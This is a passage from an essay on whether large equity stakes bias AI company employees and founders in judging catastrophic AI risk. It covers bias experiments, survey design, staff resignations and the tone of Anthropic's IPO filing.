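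The mortgage managers timed their home sales no better than the other groups, and some of them bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones near the peak. That suggests they sincerely misjudged the market, as bank chiefs who lost fortunes on their own shares probably did. It is less clear whether their bonuses caused the mistake, because millions of people without such bonuses also thought house prices would keep rising.

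Anthropic's staff made a somewhat similar choice in the 2026 tender offer, when they sold less stock than investors wanted to buy. Like the mortgage managers, they seem to have believed in what they were building. But someone could expect the shares to rise and still doubt that the technology is safe.

### From five pounds to ten million dollars

Bias appears even with small sums, and in some experiments with no financial stake at all. Controlled studies show little sign that it grows in proportion to the money. The best guess is that it rises quickly when a person first acquires an interest and slowly after that.

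That guess is much less certain for the sums at AI companies. The median Anthropic holding, about $10 million if Hill's estimates are right, is around 1.5 million times as large as Engelmann's £5 loss. If every 50-fold increase added another 2.7 percentage points to the bias, as the £5 loss may have done, going from £5 to $10 million would add about ten points, which would matter a great deal in a judgment about catastrophe. No experiment has tested stakes near this size, because it would cost too much.

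Engelmann's experiment also kept the possible loss at a fifth of what each person had been given, either 10p out of 50p or £5 out of £25. If people respond to the proportion of their money at risk, the two conditions should have produced about the same bias, as they did. The proportion of a person's wealth at stake might then matter more than the sum. An employee with 90% of her wealth in one company's shares would be in a worse position to judge the company than an investor with the same number of shares and a fortune elsewhere.

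A larger stake may change how people act even if it doesn't change what they believe. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his view of OpenAI's dangers with most of his family's wealth at risk, but many people who shared his view might have signed the company's agreement to stay silent. A large enough sum can also lead someone to postpone a resignation, avoid an awkward meeting or leave a doubt out of a report.

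### What AI staff believe

The most direct test would be to ask people at AI companies how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much equity they hold. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published that comparison. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Comparing staff at Anthropic with staff at an ordinary software company could therefore mislead, because the two groups would differ in their familiarity with AI safety as well as in their equity.

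A simple comparison of staff with outsiders would have a more serious problem, because people who think AI is probably safe are more willing to take a job building it, and those who become alarmed are more likely to leave. If staff turned out to be less worried than outsiders, they might have been just as optimistic before anyone offered them equity. A finding that staff were more worried would be equally hard to interpret. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so its staff could be more worried than most researchers and still less worried than they would have been without the equity.

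Comparing employees who started at different times could help separate the effect of money from the effect of hiring. On 3 December 2026, a $1 million grant from autumn 2024 was worth nearly 20 times as much as one priced at the May 2026 funding round, so two people in the same job can have very different stakes. They might also differ in outlook, since the earlier recruit joined a smaller and riskier company. Comparing people who joined shortly before and after one funding round would reduce that problem, but their stakes would also differ less.

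If estimates of the danger typically vary by 15 percentage points around the average, such a survey would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of three points. Anthropic is large enough for that, but its staff would have to answer honestly about both their wealth and their fears. Surveying the same people several times would require fewer of them. The company's share price rose by 64% between its low in the week after the IPO and 3 December, and a researcher who had surveyed the same staff at both points could have checked whether they worried less as their wealth grew.

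In the meantime, outsiders have to rely on individuals who speak in public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

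Important members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed his view while keeping their jobs, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Hopkins names Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. One of Coxon's colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

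The IPO was only two months away, and staff who agreed with Coxon and were still at the company very probably had large stakes of their own. So a large stake doesn't always prevent someone from seeing a danger or speaking about it. But we can't tell from a handful of outspoken people how the other 5,000 or so were affected, and any who had talked themselves out of their worries would have had none to voice.

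### When leaders warn of catastrophe

The leaders of AI companies have the largest stakes, and several have warned about extinction for years. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. If having billions of dollars at stake kept people from seeing danger, the heads of these companies should be the least likely to give such warnings.

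Critics reply that the warnings help sell the product, because a system that might end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Alarm may also lead to regulations that only large companies can afford to follow, and a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit researchers who would refuse to work elsewhere.

Critics are right that warning about AI can be profitable, but some leaders of AI companies were worried before they founded them. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote a widely read paper on the risk of accidents from AI in 2016, almost five years before they helped to found Anthropic. These early statements make it likely that their concern is real.

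A person whose concern about a danger is sincere and realistic can still be biased about the remedy. The value of a founder's shares depends much more on the company continuing to build AI than on the public believing that AI is safe. It is therefore convenient for an owner to believe that AI is dangerous, that others will build it anyway, and that the world is better off if careful people like him stay in front. Amodei could be right about the 25% and still give this argument more credit than he would if he owned no shares.

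Money may make the argument harder for Anthropic's founders to give up, but it can't explain why they first accepted it, since their shares were worth little when they started the company. The students in Babcock's experiment became less biased when they wrote down the weaknesses in their own case. An AI company could do something similar by stating in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop.

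### Does Anthropic's filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's leaders considerably played down the danger of AI in the company's registration statement, a document for prospective investors. He objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a routine problem.

Some other readers had nearly the opposite reaction. Several news reports treated the phrase "existential risks to humanity" as the most striking thing in the document, and few companies have put anything like it in a prospectus. Both reactions can be fair, because the filing is alarming next to other companies' filings but mild next to an estimate of a 25% chance of disaster.

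The filing's legal form may innocently explain its mild tone. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI argued that risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money, and that lawyers have no settled language for a risk to everyone's life. It expected Anthropic to describe the danger in more familiar terms. It also noted that if the filing understated the risk, a senior safety researcher would be publicly contradicting his own company's filing, which could itself be a legal problem.

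The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of. A long list of warnings is therefore weak evidence that a company is being candid, and a dull tone is similarly weak evidence of deceit. Lawyers help write such a document for the whole company, so it reveals little about how any one founder's $20 billion stake affects his private opinion.

Anthropic's internal discussions of risk are not public, so outsiders can only compare the filing with what its leaders and staff have said elsewhere.
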